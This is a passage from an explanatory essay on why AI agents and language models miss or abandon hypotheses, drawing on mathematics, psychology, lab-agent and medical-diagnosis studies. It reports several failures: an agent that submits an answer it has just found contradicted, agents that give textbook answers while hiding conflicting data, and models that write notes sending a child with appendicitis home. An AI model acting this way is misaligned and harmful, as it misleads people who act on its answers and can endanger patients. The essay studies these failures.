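Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't always determine the input.

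The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that for a general map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, with only 360 coefficients to adjust. Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the use of AI. He then showed how someone could have found a counterexample with elementary mathematics.

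An AI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) points out that the counterexample used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem didn't usually use. In this case, the model found an approach that the experts weren't considering.

Models can achieve these successes while finding few of the possible explanations, because refuting a conjecture takes only one counterexample. The day after the first counterexample was published, another mathematician published an infinite family of them (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). Claude Fable 5 could have missed nearly all of these and still settled the question. But in diagnosis, many explanations may fit the evidence, and finding one doesn't help if it is wrong. Lists of successes are also weak evidence of how often models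 fail, and the two-dimensional case of the conjecture is still open.

People also told the models where to look. Alpöge's announcement credits a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that a mathematician told ChatGPT 5.6 that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might have a small counterexample. ChatGPT then disproved the related conjecture. The models in the null-hypothesis study received no such hint.

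### What a cheap and certain check contributes

An automatic check can make even a very unreliable source of ideas useful. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct counterexample. If a program can recognise correct counterexamples, a mathematician can make 3,000 attempts and have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Without the program, the mathematician would have to search all 3,000 candidates for the correct ones, of which there would be about three on average.

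The Jacobian counterexample was unusually easy to check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof dated 20 July, the same day it gives for the announcement. Other results take more work to check. An internal Claude model settled another old question by finding that the six-dimensional sphere admits a complex structure, but the paper is about 120 pages long. Checkers also have to make sure that a counterexample meets the conjecture's conditions. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten conjectures that AI disproved in 2026, but says another disproof was reportedly invalid because the system had used an object that the conjecture excludes.

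Most diagnosis has no check of this kind. A program can often establish that an explanation fits the evidence, as in HypoSpace, but false explanations may fit too. Both of the engineer's remaining structures fit, and the engineer needs a new experiment to tell them apart. Such experiments can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and their results can be wrong.

A language model's opinion also can't replace the experiment. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the same hypotheses that the scientists rated, and the correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on novelty, feasibility or probability. The scientists didn't test the hypotheses either, but only judged how likely each one was.

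Some faults do allow a check that is nearly as reliable as a calculation. An agent that suspects the laptop's clock can correct the time and reload the page. If the page loads, and fails again when the agent sets the clock back to 2019, the diagnosis is almost certainly right. An agent that can try and undo each repair this easily can work through a long list of unlikely causes. It can't experiment as freely on a company's live database, so it has to choose among its explanations before testing them.

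## Do agents change their explanation when the evidence goes against it?

Suppose the laptop agent blames the website's servers, and then a phone on the same Wi-Fi opens the page. If the agent has never thought of the clock, this contradiction may be the only sign that its list of explanations is incomplete. To benefit from such a contradiction, the agent has to run a test that could produce one, accept the result, and think of a better explanation. It has a missing hypothesis if it looks for a better explanation and can't find one, but it won't look at all if it explains the result away or never runs such a test.

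### Tests that can only agree

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The experimenter told them whether each triple fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase, but participants tended to think of something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and to test it with triples like 8, 10, 12. These also fitted the true rule, so the experimenter kept saying yes, and few people found the rule.

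Psychologists called this habit confirmation bias and traditionally regarded it as irrational. Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that the value of a test depends on how the hypothesis differs from the truth. In a positive test, the triple fits the current hypothesis, and in a negative test it doesn't. Here are three wrong hypotheses that all fit 2, 4, 6:

| Hypothesis | Positive test | Negative test |
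|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two (too narrow) | 8, 10, 12: yes, as expected | 1, 2, 3: yes, so the hypothesis is false |
| Three different numbers (too broad) | 6, 4, 2: no, so the hypothesis is false | 5, 5, 5: no, as expected |
| Three even numbers (partly overlapping) | 6, 4, 2: no, so the hypothesis is false | 1, 2, 3: yes, so the hypothesis is false |

A hypothesis can pass any number of positive tests if it is too narrow, or any number of negative tests if it is too broad. People who don't know which mistake they have made should therefore try both kinds of test.

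*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turns Wason's task into a word game, because language models have very likely read about the original. The player sees three items, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, and has to name the category the designers have in mind. Here the answer is "animal", but all three examples are vertebrates, so the player's first hypothesis is usually too narrow. On each turn, the player either states a hypothesis and tests three more items, or guesses the answer. A second copy of the same model replies. The game ends after a correct guess or 20 turns.

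Across 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat found the category 75% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extra training in reasoning, found it 41% of the time. The smallest models did poorly even with such training, and GPT-5-Nano found the category only 12% of the time. Models that relied on positive tests did worse. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training.

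The pattern also held for individual games after Bertolazzi and colleagues allowed for differences between models. They estimate that the odds of success are about one eighth as high when 75% of tests are positive as when 25% are. Mistakes by the copy that replied had no clear effect, although a person checked only one test and one guess from each game. The study didn't make any model change how it tested, so it can't establish that negative tests caused the successes. A model that reasons well may both test more widely and think of better hypotheses.

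The answers in this game are ordinary categories like "food" and "plant", which every model can name. A player that tests only vertebrates gets no evidence against "vertebrate", so it isn't ignoring evidence by keeping that hypothesis. If it guesses "vertebrate", though, it learns from the reply "Incorrect" that it needs another hypothesis. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which uses number rules like Wason's, models alternate between tests and guesses but receive replies only to the tests, so they can keep a hypothesis that is too narrow until the end.

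### Ignoring a result

The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied received plenty of feedback from the simulations, measurements and chemical tests they ran. In 626 of the agents' traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps and drew arrows between them, for example from a test to its result, or from a result to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program then searched these diagrams for predefined patterns.

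One pattern is a result with no arrow leading on from it, which is how the researchers found unused evidence in 68% of traces. Another pattern is a result that leads the agent to replace one hypothesis with a new one. Ríos-García and colleagues found such a revision in only 26% of traces, and in 71% the agent never revised a hypothesis at all. The rates differed considerably between the three models:

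| Share of traces with this pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unused result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Another passage in the same paper gives revision rates of 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. The rates in the table fit the overall figure of 26% much better than these do, but the exact rates are uncertain.

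Some of the other 74% of traces are not failures to revise, because the agent had the right hypothesis from the start or was following a routine procedure that gave it little to revise. An unresolved contradiction is a clearer sign of a problem. The count of unused results can also mislead, because a trace is counted if it has even one, and an agent that runs many tests has more chances to leave one unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, has the highest rate. These figures may not hold for the stronger models released since.

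In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was identifying a molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the same ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

The agent may have kept its first explanation because it had no other hypothesis, which can look the same as refusing to give one up. It proposed no other molecule after noticing the contradiction. An agent that must submit an answer and has only one candidate will probably submit it, however badly it fits.

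In another trace, a tool gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one, but the agent guessed other structures one by one without checking the list. Generating more hypotheses would not have helped, because the correct one was already in the agent's history.

GPT-4o made a different mistake while setting up a simulation of silicon. It mistook a folder for a file, and the simulation failed several times. After a later failure, the model suggested that the material was heating up too fast, but it never revisited its mistake about the folder. It could think of new explanations, but it added them to a false belief instead of questioning it.

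### Starting from somebody else's steps

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested how much an agent's earlier steps affect its chances of solving a task. They chose tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of attempts and started new runs with either the first one or two steps of an old run or all but its last one or two. The scaffold ran the old tool calls again, so the agent continued from the state they produced, as if it had taken the steps itself.

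Giving agents just one or two steps from a successful run improved their results on a routine task, building a program to predict the properties of materials. Early steps didn't help when agents had to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution. On those tasks, agents succeeded more often only when they received nearly the whole run, which already included most of the work of finding the answer.

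Steps from failed runs reduced success most in these identification tasks. Agents that continued from nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time, compared with at least 40% in the routine task. Agents starting from scratch had solved all of these tasks at least sometimes, so the failed steps must have made the right answer much harder to find.

The most natural explanation is that the agents kept to the mistaken reasoning in their history, but the failed steps may also have used up resources. In the ion task, the agent has a limited volume of solution, and repeating the old tests uses some of it. An agent might therefore have doubted the explanation it inherited but had too little solution left to test another.

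The researchers also estimated what best predicted an agent's success. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions about each domain. This ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix agents' reasoning. However, they compared only two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. Neither made the agent propose a rival explanation or respond to a contradiction, so the 1.5% is a poor guide to how much a scaffold that did so could help.

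### The same culprit from first clue to last

A simpler way to study revision is to supply the evidence gradually and ask for an answer each time. Salimi and colleagues did this in AbductionBench, their collection of abduction tests, with cases in which a model must name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, including the group's motives, techniques and past incidents. The model received them over four to six turns and named one group after each turn, with access to all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers.

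Eight models worked through 50 cases each. In 78.5% of these 400 episodes, the model named the same group on every turn. Seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. The models' final scores imply that about 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, so the models corrected roughly one in 50 of these after seeing more evidence.

Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a model sticks to the explanation it formed from the first evidence. The models may instead have known too little about the right group to recognise it. Qwen 3.5 2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never reached the right one, so anchoring alone can't explain its failures. The later evidence may also have fitted the first answer reasonably well, since different groups can share motives and techniques.

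Giving a model all the evidence at once, in a new conversation, would help distinguish these possibilities. If it then named the right group, its earlier answers had probably kept it from doing so before. If it was still wrong, it probably lacked the knowledge. In most episodes, the current results are consistent with either cause.

The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, the working-out that many models can do before they answer. With reasoning on, the models might have revised their answers more often as new evidence came in. Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't allow reasoning to be turned off, so the researchers set it to the minimum. That model was also the most accurate, and its accuracy rose from 40% on the first turn to 44% on the last. Each model attempted each case only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

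### Leaving the first rule without finding the right one

Children face a similar problem in the Box Task. A hundred children aged seven to ten watched a teacher open the red box with a red key and explain that the colours have to match. In fact, the number on the key has to match the number of shapes on the box, and the red key fitted the red box by coincidence. The children then had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. Although 66% of them opened every box, only 15% then used the true rule to choose keys for new boxes.

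In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simulated version of a task with keys and boxes. Each model wrote its hypotheses as short programs that predicted which key would open which box. A separate algorithm chose the next key to try and, after each attempt, had the model rewrite the hypothesis that fitted the results worst.

The models always began with the colour rule, whereas 21 of the children first tried a key that broke it. The prompt gave the models the colour rule as a starting hypothesis, so beginning with it doesn't show that they would keep it against the evidence, and they did abandon it. In two runs that the paper describes, GPT-5.2 had reached the true rule by the 14th attempt in one and the 18th in the other. DeepSeek V3.2 opened the boxes but never found the true rule, even when it had a full description of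 the boxes and every correct key worked.

DeepSeek V3.2's failure is the clearest case here of a missing hypothesis. The algorithm repeatedly prompted the model for new hypotheses, so it couldn't simply keep the old one, but it never wrote the right one. Models that failed this task typically explained each success separately, with one reason why a key opened the first box and another for the second. These separate explanations fit every success so far, which removes the contradiction that might have led the model to look for a single rule, but they are of little use for a new box.

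The algorithm decided when to revise, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have abandoned the colour rule unprompted. Qin and colleagues say they don't treat the language model program as a model of how children think. They found that its hypotheses were mostly simple matches of colour, shape or number. It never proposed a stranger rule, such as the right key changing after ten attempts.

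The Box Task also shows why an agent shouldn't always drop a hypothesis after one bad result. The real locks were sometimes stiff, so a correct key could fail. Let ρ be the probability that a correct key works. If a hypothesis predicts that a key will open a box, the probability of a failure is 1 − ρ under that hypothesis and 1 under a rival that predicts failure. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of the hypothesis against its rival by 1 − ρ. If correct keys always work, one failure eliminates the hypothesis. If they work 70% of the time, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.3, and the fourth takes them below one hundredth of their starting value.

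Children often tried the same key again after it failed, which is sensible if they suspected the lock was at fault. Qin and colleagues could reproduce the children's behaviour well only with a statistical model that included both this doubt about the evidence and a way to invent new hypotheses. An agent in a laboratory faces the same choice when a measurement contradicts its explanation, because the measurement may be wrong, but it can often repeat the measurement to check. The agent that kept the isopropyl ester blamed the simulation without checking whether it was at fault.

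### When the data contradict what the model already knows

An agent's first explanation can also come from its training. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested for this by editing the evidence behind biology questions. One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a dataset of gene activity in single cells. The textbook answer is PECAM1.

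They made three kinds of edited dataset. In the first, they shuffled the cells and genes, which should make no difference. In the second, they removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. In the third, they reversed the evidence, for example by swapping two genes' measurements so that the data supported a different option. They confirmed with a statistic chosen in advance that each edit had the intended effect. The agent worked on each version separately and wasn't told that it had been edited.

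On 18 benchmark questions, agents running Claude models answered 95% correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, one agent noticed that the gene was absent, still chose it as "the only option left", and received full marks.

Zhang and Li therefore propose a stricter score, evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent earns credit for a question only if it meets three conditions:

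- It answers correctly with the original data.
- It changes its answer, or reports that the data can't support one, when the evidence is gone.
- It switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way.

The Claude agents scored 41% on this measure, less than half their ordinary accuracy.

These failures can't come from a missing hypothesis, because the question lists the alternative answer. The agents also weren't defending something they had said earlier, since every run started afresh. Zhang and Li tested whether prior knowledge was responsible by hiding the genes' names in ten of the tasks. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data and reach the new answer, but they often preferred what they already knew when they recognised a gene.

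Preferring the textbook answer to the data isn't always a mistake. PECAM1 is a well-established marker, so a biologist whose data suggested otherwise might first suspect a labelling error, and by Bayes' rule a strong prior can reasonably outweigh one surprising dataset. Choosing "the only option left" is a valid inference if exactly one option must be right and the data rule out the others. But the question was about the supplied data, and an agent that gives the textbook answer without mentioning the conflict hides it from whoever has to act on the answer. The score doesn't distinguish this agent from a more careful one that keeps the textbook answer but warns that the reversed data look wrong, because neither gets credit.

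## Why do language models miss diagnoses in medicine?

Medical researchers have studied for decades how doctors fix on a first explanation and stop looking. Researchers who test language models on medical cases have borrowed terms from that work, and several conclude that models also settle on a diagnosis too early. Most of these tests can't show whether a model failed to think of the correct diagnosis. They give better evidence that models often answer before they have the findings that would point to the right disease.

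### How doctors build and narrow a list

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that a clinician considers for a patient's findings. If a woman comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, the doctor will think of several candidates within minutes, such as a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a collapsed lung, pneumonia and a strained muscle. The strained muscle is on the list because it is common, and the clot is there, even if it is unlikely, because it could kill her if missed.

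The doctor then picks questions and tests whose results should differ between the possible diagnoses. For example, a chest X-ray usually reveals a collapsed lung but often looks normal when there is a clot. Each result changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the doctor thinks a clot is 20% likely, the odds are 1 to 4. A negative blood test that is ten times less likely with a clot than without one lowers the odds to 1 to 40, or about 2%.

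New findings can also add to the list. If her blood pressure is much higher in one arm than in the other, none of the five candidates explains it well, and the doctor should think of a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. The search can end when one condition accounts for the findings and the dangerous alternatives are unlikely enough. Doctors are rarely certain, and they often start treatment before the list is down to one.

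### Is the cause bias or lack of knowledge?

Premature closure means settling on an answer before the evidence or the alternatives warrant it. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) reviewed 100 cases of wrong, late or missed diagnosis. It found faults in the doctors' thinking or information gathering in 74 of them, and the most common fault was premature closure. Only 11 of the 320 faults were gaps in knowledge or skill.

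However, reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong may see bias too readily. In *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Zwaan et al., 2017), doctors who looked for biases in written cases found about twice as many when the ending implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

Norman and colleagues argued in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017) that many errors attributed to bias come from gaps in knowledge. A doctor who has never learned that an aortic tear can cause chest pain will stop looking too soon from lack of knowledge rather than haste. A reminder to keep looking, which should help when the cause is bias, will do little for a doctor who doesn't know the disease.

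Experiments give some support to the knowledge side. In a controlled trial, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) taught senior medical students to watch for biases, including the habit of stopping after one finding, but the training made no clear difference to their diagnoses. In a randomised experiment, Mamede and colleagues (2024) gave doctors in training cases that had misleading findings near the start in some versions. These findings harmed diagnosis more among doctors who knew less about what distinguishes the true disease from similar ones. Bias and ignorance may therefore combine to cause errors, when an early finding suggests the wrong disease and the doctor knows too little to notice.

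### An 80% failure rate

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis, but they usually got the final diagnosis right.

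Each question had several right options, and Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included all of them and no wrong ones. The models may therefore have left the true disease off their lists less often than their failure rate of four in five suggests. If the woman with chest pain had a clot, a model that listed the clot, a heart attack and pneumonia would still fail for leaving out a collapsed lung. It would also fail if it listed everything in the answer key and added a panic attack.

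Requiring a model to get every condition right is a very strict standard when the list is long. Suppose a question has ten possible conditions and a model correctly includes or excludes each one 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

The gap was much smaller on the study's other measure, raw accuracy, which evidently gives credit for partly correct answers. After adjusting for differences between cases and types of model, the researchers estimated that accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. Every model's overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%.

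Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models "collapse prematurely onto single" answers, whereas clinicians keep their uncertainty and refine it. The failure rate is weak evidence for this because it includes lists that were too long as well as too short. The final diagnosis is also easier, since the model has seen the test results by then. No clinicians answered the same questions, so doctors might have failed nearly as often under the same rule. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, and even the newest models they tested, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are now well behind the best.

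### Choosing an answer when none is right

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested more directly whether models commit to an answer when they shouldn't. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which draws on US medical licensing exams, and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a similar African collection. They removed the correct option from half of the questions in each set and told the models they could decline to choose. They also tested the models on open-ended health questions from the HealthBench benchmark and on 191 questions that doctors wrote to push models into unsafe answers.

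The table shows how often each model wrongly committed to an answer, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt. The safety prompt told the model to decline when uncertain, ask for missing context, send urgent cases for care and refuse unsafe requests.

| Model | AfriMed-QA, right option removed | MedQA, right option removed | Adversarial questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
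| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% → 45% | 55% → 48% | 77% → 62% | 34% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% → 47% | 64% → 42% | 74% → 54% | 21% → 16% |
| Grok 3 | 73% → 34% | 75% → 29% | 90% → 76% | 24% → 16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74% → 48% | 78% → 53% | 91% → 82% | 45% → 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% → 66% | 81% → 65% | 59% → 51% | 25% → 19% |

The safety prompt helped every model, but on average the models still chose a wrong option on nearly half of the altered exam questions. Grok 3 improved most, partly because it became too cautious, and it answered fewer intact questions correctly. The other four lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those.

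The altered exam questions are a medical version of the bad lot, and models make the same mistake with "none of the above" questions in other subjects. The questions still described the patient fully, so the models didn't lack evidence. But they only had to choose an option or decline, so we can't tell from their answers whether they knew which disease was missing. A model might recognise the disease, fail to find it among the options and pick the nearest one because exam questions normally include the correct answer.

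In the open-ended tests, Handler and colleagues use "premature closure" more broadly, to mean any specific guidance a model gives when it should have asked for more information, expressed uncertainty, refused or sent the patient for care. The models did this most often when a question lacked important details but didn't sound dangerous, in 81% of such cases on average. The rate was 19% when a question lacked details but sounded urgent.

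In one of these failures, the model offered plenty of hypotheses. A patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave almost no other information. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 wrote a detailed differential diagnosis and interim advice before recommending follow-up care, and it scored 0.08. With the safety prompt, it mentioned possible causes briefly, put an examination by a health professional first and explained when to seek emergency care. This response scored 0.75, although it discussed fewer causes.

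An adversarial question described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes under both prompts, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. These models produced the right hypothesis but still followed an unsafe instruction, so longer lists of diseases would not have prevented the error. Handler and colleagues relied mainly on other language models to judge the open-ended answers, so the rates for those answers are less certain than the rates for the exam questions.

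### Answering before the decisive finding

An experimenter can show a model the rest of a case to learn whether an early mistake comes from missing knowledge or missing evidence. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,050 cases from published medical reports. A model saw ten candidate diagnoses and received one finding at a time. After each finding, it could wait for the next one or give a final answer.

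In one case, a 56-year-old man had been gradually losing hearing in his right ear for a year. He had had surgery on that ear 21 years earlier. His eardrum was dull and thick, and surgeons found a clay-like substance and thick brown fluid in his middle ear. A reader could tell that he had a fungus ball only from the ninth finding, a microscope examination that showed a tangle of branching fungal threads. A model that attributed his hearing loss to ordinary fluid after the sixth finding would be wrong, but it would not have ignored evidence of a fungus, because it had not yet been given any.

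Feng and colleagues define the sufficiency boundary as the earliest point at which the findings rule out the other nine candidate diagnoses. Three language models located it independently, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, the boundary came after about 21 of 26 findings. Nine models were then tested on these cases, and the share of cases they answered before the boundary ranged from 15.8% for Kimi-K2.5 to 99.1% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

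For each case that a model had answered too early and wrongly, the researchers gave the model the findings up to the boundary in a new conversation, without its earlier answer. The models now gave the highest probability to the right disease in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model, so many of the wrong answers clearly came from stopping too soon. AbductionBench had no such check for its cyberattack cases.

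Feng and colleagues also reran the early cases with a gate, because ranking a disease first in a new conversation isn't the same as diagnosing it. If a model answered before the boundary, the program discarded the answer and supplied the next finding. Once the model reached the boundary, it could answer or wait. The table gives the results for five of the nine models.

| Model | Cases answered too early | Accuracy on those cases, original run | Accuracy on the same cases, with the gate |
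|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 10.4% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 32.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 47.1% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 37.2% | 69.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | 45.5% | 77.0% |

Waiting carried no penalty in this experiment, and the gate relied on knowing where the boundary was, whereas a doctor has neither advantage. A real test takes time and money and may hurt the patient, so a doctor sometimes has good reason to act on incomplete evidence. But the models' instructions were to wait until the findings ruled out every other candidate.

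Models answered sooner when they could reason in writing before each decision. In all seven models tested this way, at least 94% of answers came too early. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of early answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Reasoning at length about incomplete findings may lead a model to settle on one candidate diagnosis too soon, though the experiment didn't establish the cause.

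Some models made the opposite mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 never gave an answer in 59.8% of the cases, even after the last finding, which was the main reason it diagnosed only 34.2% correctly. Feng and colleagues then built a scaffold that looked up the differences between easily confused diseases and had the model propose a diagnosis. In a separate call, the model checked the proposal against exact quotations from the patient's record. The scaffold raised accuracy for all five models they tried by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points.

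On a sample of 200 cases, removing the reference pages lowered accuracy by 9.0 to 14.5 points, and removing the check lowered it by 3.5 to 9.0. This fits the finding about doctors in training, since the pages described how similar diseases differ. But the largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.8, came from a shorter record of its past actions and a different response procedure, which raised its accuracy on the sample from 37.5% to 75.0% without any reference pages or check.

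The experiment can't detect missing hypotheses, because the right disease was always among the ten candidates. A model that ranks "fungus ball" first on such a list might never have thought of a fungus without it. Between a fifth and a half of the wrong early answers stayed wrong, which may reflect gaps in knowledge but not a disease missing from the list.

### Pneumonia, and also leukaemia

Doctors have to choose which findings to ask for, and one who doesn't suspect a disease may never order the test that reveals it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on this task with 20 complex cases of blood disease, nearly all of them cancers. A blood specialist wrote the cases for the study, so the models can't have read them in training. Each case had three rounds, from the first examination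 to the full genetic results. In each round, the model requested one finding at a time until it chose to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. It had no list of diseases to choose from.

One patient, a 78-year-old man, came to an emergency department with a fever, a cough, loss of appetite, and worsening tiredness and breathlessness. Without requesting any more information, the model Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection, and gave pneumonia as the source.

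A routine blood count would have shown immature blood cells called blasts and a severe shortage of normal cells, which together point to acute leukaemia. The model's reasoning included a blood count only as a step to take after the diagnosis. Blood cancer never appeared in the reasoning, although the instructions specified that the cases came from haematology.

Leukaemia was a missing hypothesis, but Kimi K2 Thinking may have known enough to think of it. Twenty-two other models got this round right. Blasts in a blood count suggest leukaemia to anyone with medical training, so asking Kimi K2 Thinking once for a list of possible diagnoses would probably have produced it. Its diagnosis of septic shock was correct but incomplete, because the man had both conditions. The model found a real condition that explained the most alarming symptoms and stopped there, which doctors call search satisficing.

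Models that requested more of the available information generally did better across the 20 cases (correlation 0.69). The models requested about 57% of it in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish this, because a model that knows more medicine also knows better what to ask for.

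The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% on a combined measure of diagnosis, alternatives and treatment. Many diagnoses lost marks for being imprecise. In the last round, 41.6% were correct, 46.8% partly correct and 11.6% wrong. A model that wrote "relapsed acute myeloid leukaemia" with one of the mutations could lose half the credit for omitting the official subtype and the patient's heart and lung complications. A language model searched 1,008 pieces of the models' reasoning for errors such as anchoring and premature closure and found them in 8.8%, so the errors it found account for only a small part of the lost marks.

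### Stopping at one disease

It is not unusual for a patient to have two conditions at once, as the man with leukaemia and septic shock did. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simulated patients with one to four conditions each. In each interview, a model could ask the patient up to 20 questions and then had to select all of the patient's conditions from a supplied list. No model identified the exact set in more than 10% of interviews.

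Comparing interviews with complete records helps separate the causes of missed diagnoses. In one of the two collections of patients, Gemini-3.8-Flash identified the exact diagnosis for 76% of patients with a single condition when it could read the whole record, but for only 22% when it had to ask questions. Most of those failures therefore came from the interview. For patients with two conditions, it succeeded only 23% of the time with the whole record and 8% of the time in interviews. A simple statistical program trained on such records recovered at least 79% of the sets of conditions in this collection, so the records contained enough information.

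Kesmen and colleagues describe the models as tracking a single hypothesis. The models kept asking about the disease that the opening symptoms suggested, and usually found a second one only when a visible finding pointed to it. Making them ask more questions didn't solve this, because the diagnoses they added were mostly wrong. Under the exact-match score, as under the one Rao and colleagues used, a single extra disease makes the answer wrong. Even when there was only one condition to find, the models often named it and then added others.

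### A system that outperformed physicians

The strongest evidence that language models can overcome these problems is a *Science* study of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

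Nori and colleagues described an earlier version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second chooses tests that would distinguish them, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the work. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. The system then writes its diagnosis without being given a list of candidates to choose from.

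A system that has to write out its own diagnosis can be correct only if it generates the true disease as a hypothesis. If the newer study also used this format, MAI-DxO generated the true disease in at least 83% of the very hard cases, and missing hypotheses can account for at most the other 17%.

The underlying model may contribute more to the accuracy than the roles it plays. In the 2025 evaluation, OpenAI's o3 was right 78.6% of the time without the roles. The standard version of MAI-DxO, using the same model, reached 79.9% and spent less than a third as much on medical tests. A more expensive version reached 85.5%. The roles mainly made the search cheaper, at least with a model that was already strong.

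Differences in study design explain much of the contrast with the less favourable studies. Microsoft scored the final diagnosis and didn't require a complete list of alternatives. The final diagnosis was also where models did best in the study by Rao and colleagues. Microsoft's cases all had an answer, so a system wasn't penalised for always giving a diagnosis, whereas Handler and colleagues deliberately removed the answer. Braitsch and colleagues required an exact subtype and a treatment plan, and gave the models no special scaffold.

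The comparison with physicians also needs care, because journals publish cases like these for being puzzling, and generalists would normally send many of these patients to a specialist. Such cases can't show how often a system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a minor illness. The typical emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO's lead on them was smaller, though still 33 percentage points.

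## Why do software agents blame the wrong cause?

Debugging is like medical diagnosis, but wrong diagnoses should be easier to catch because an engineer can usually change the program and run it again. Agents still often look in the wrong place or test too little, and some of their tests pass even though the diagnosis is wrong.

### A customer charged twice

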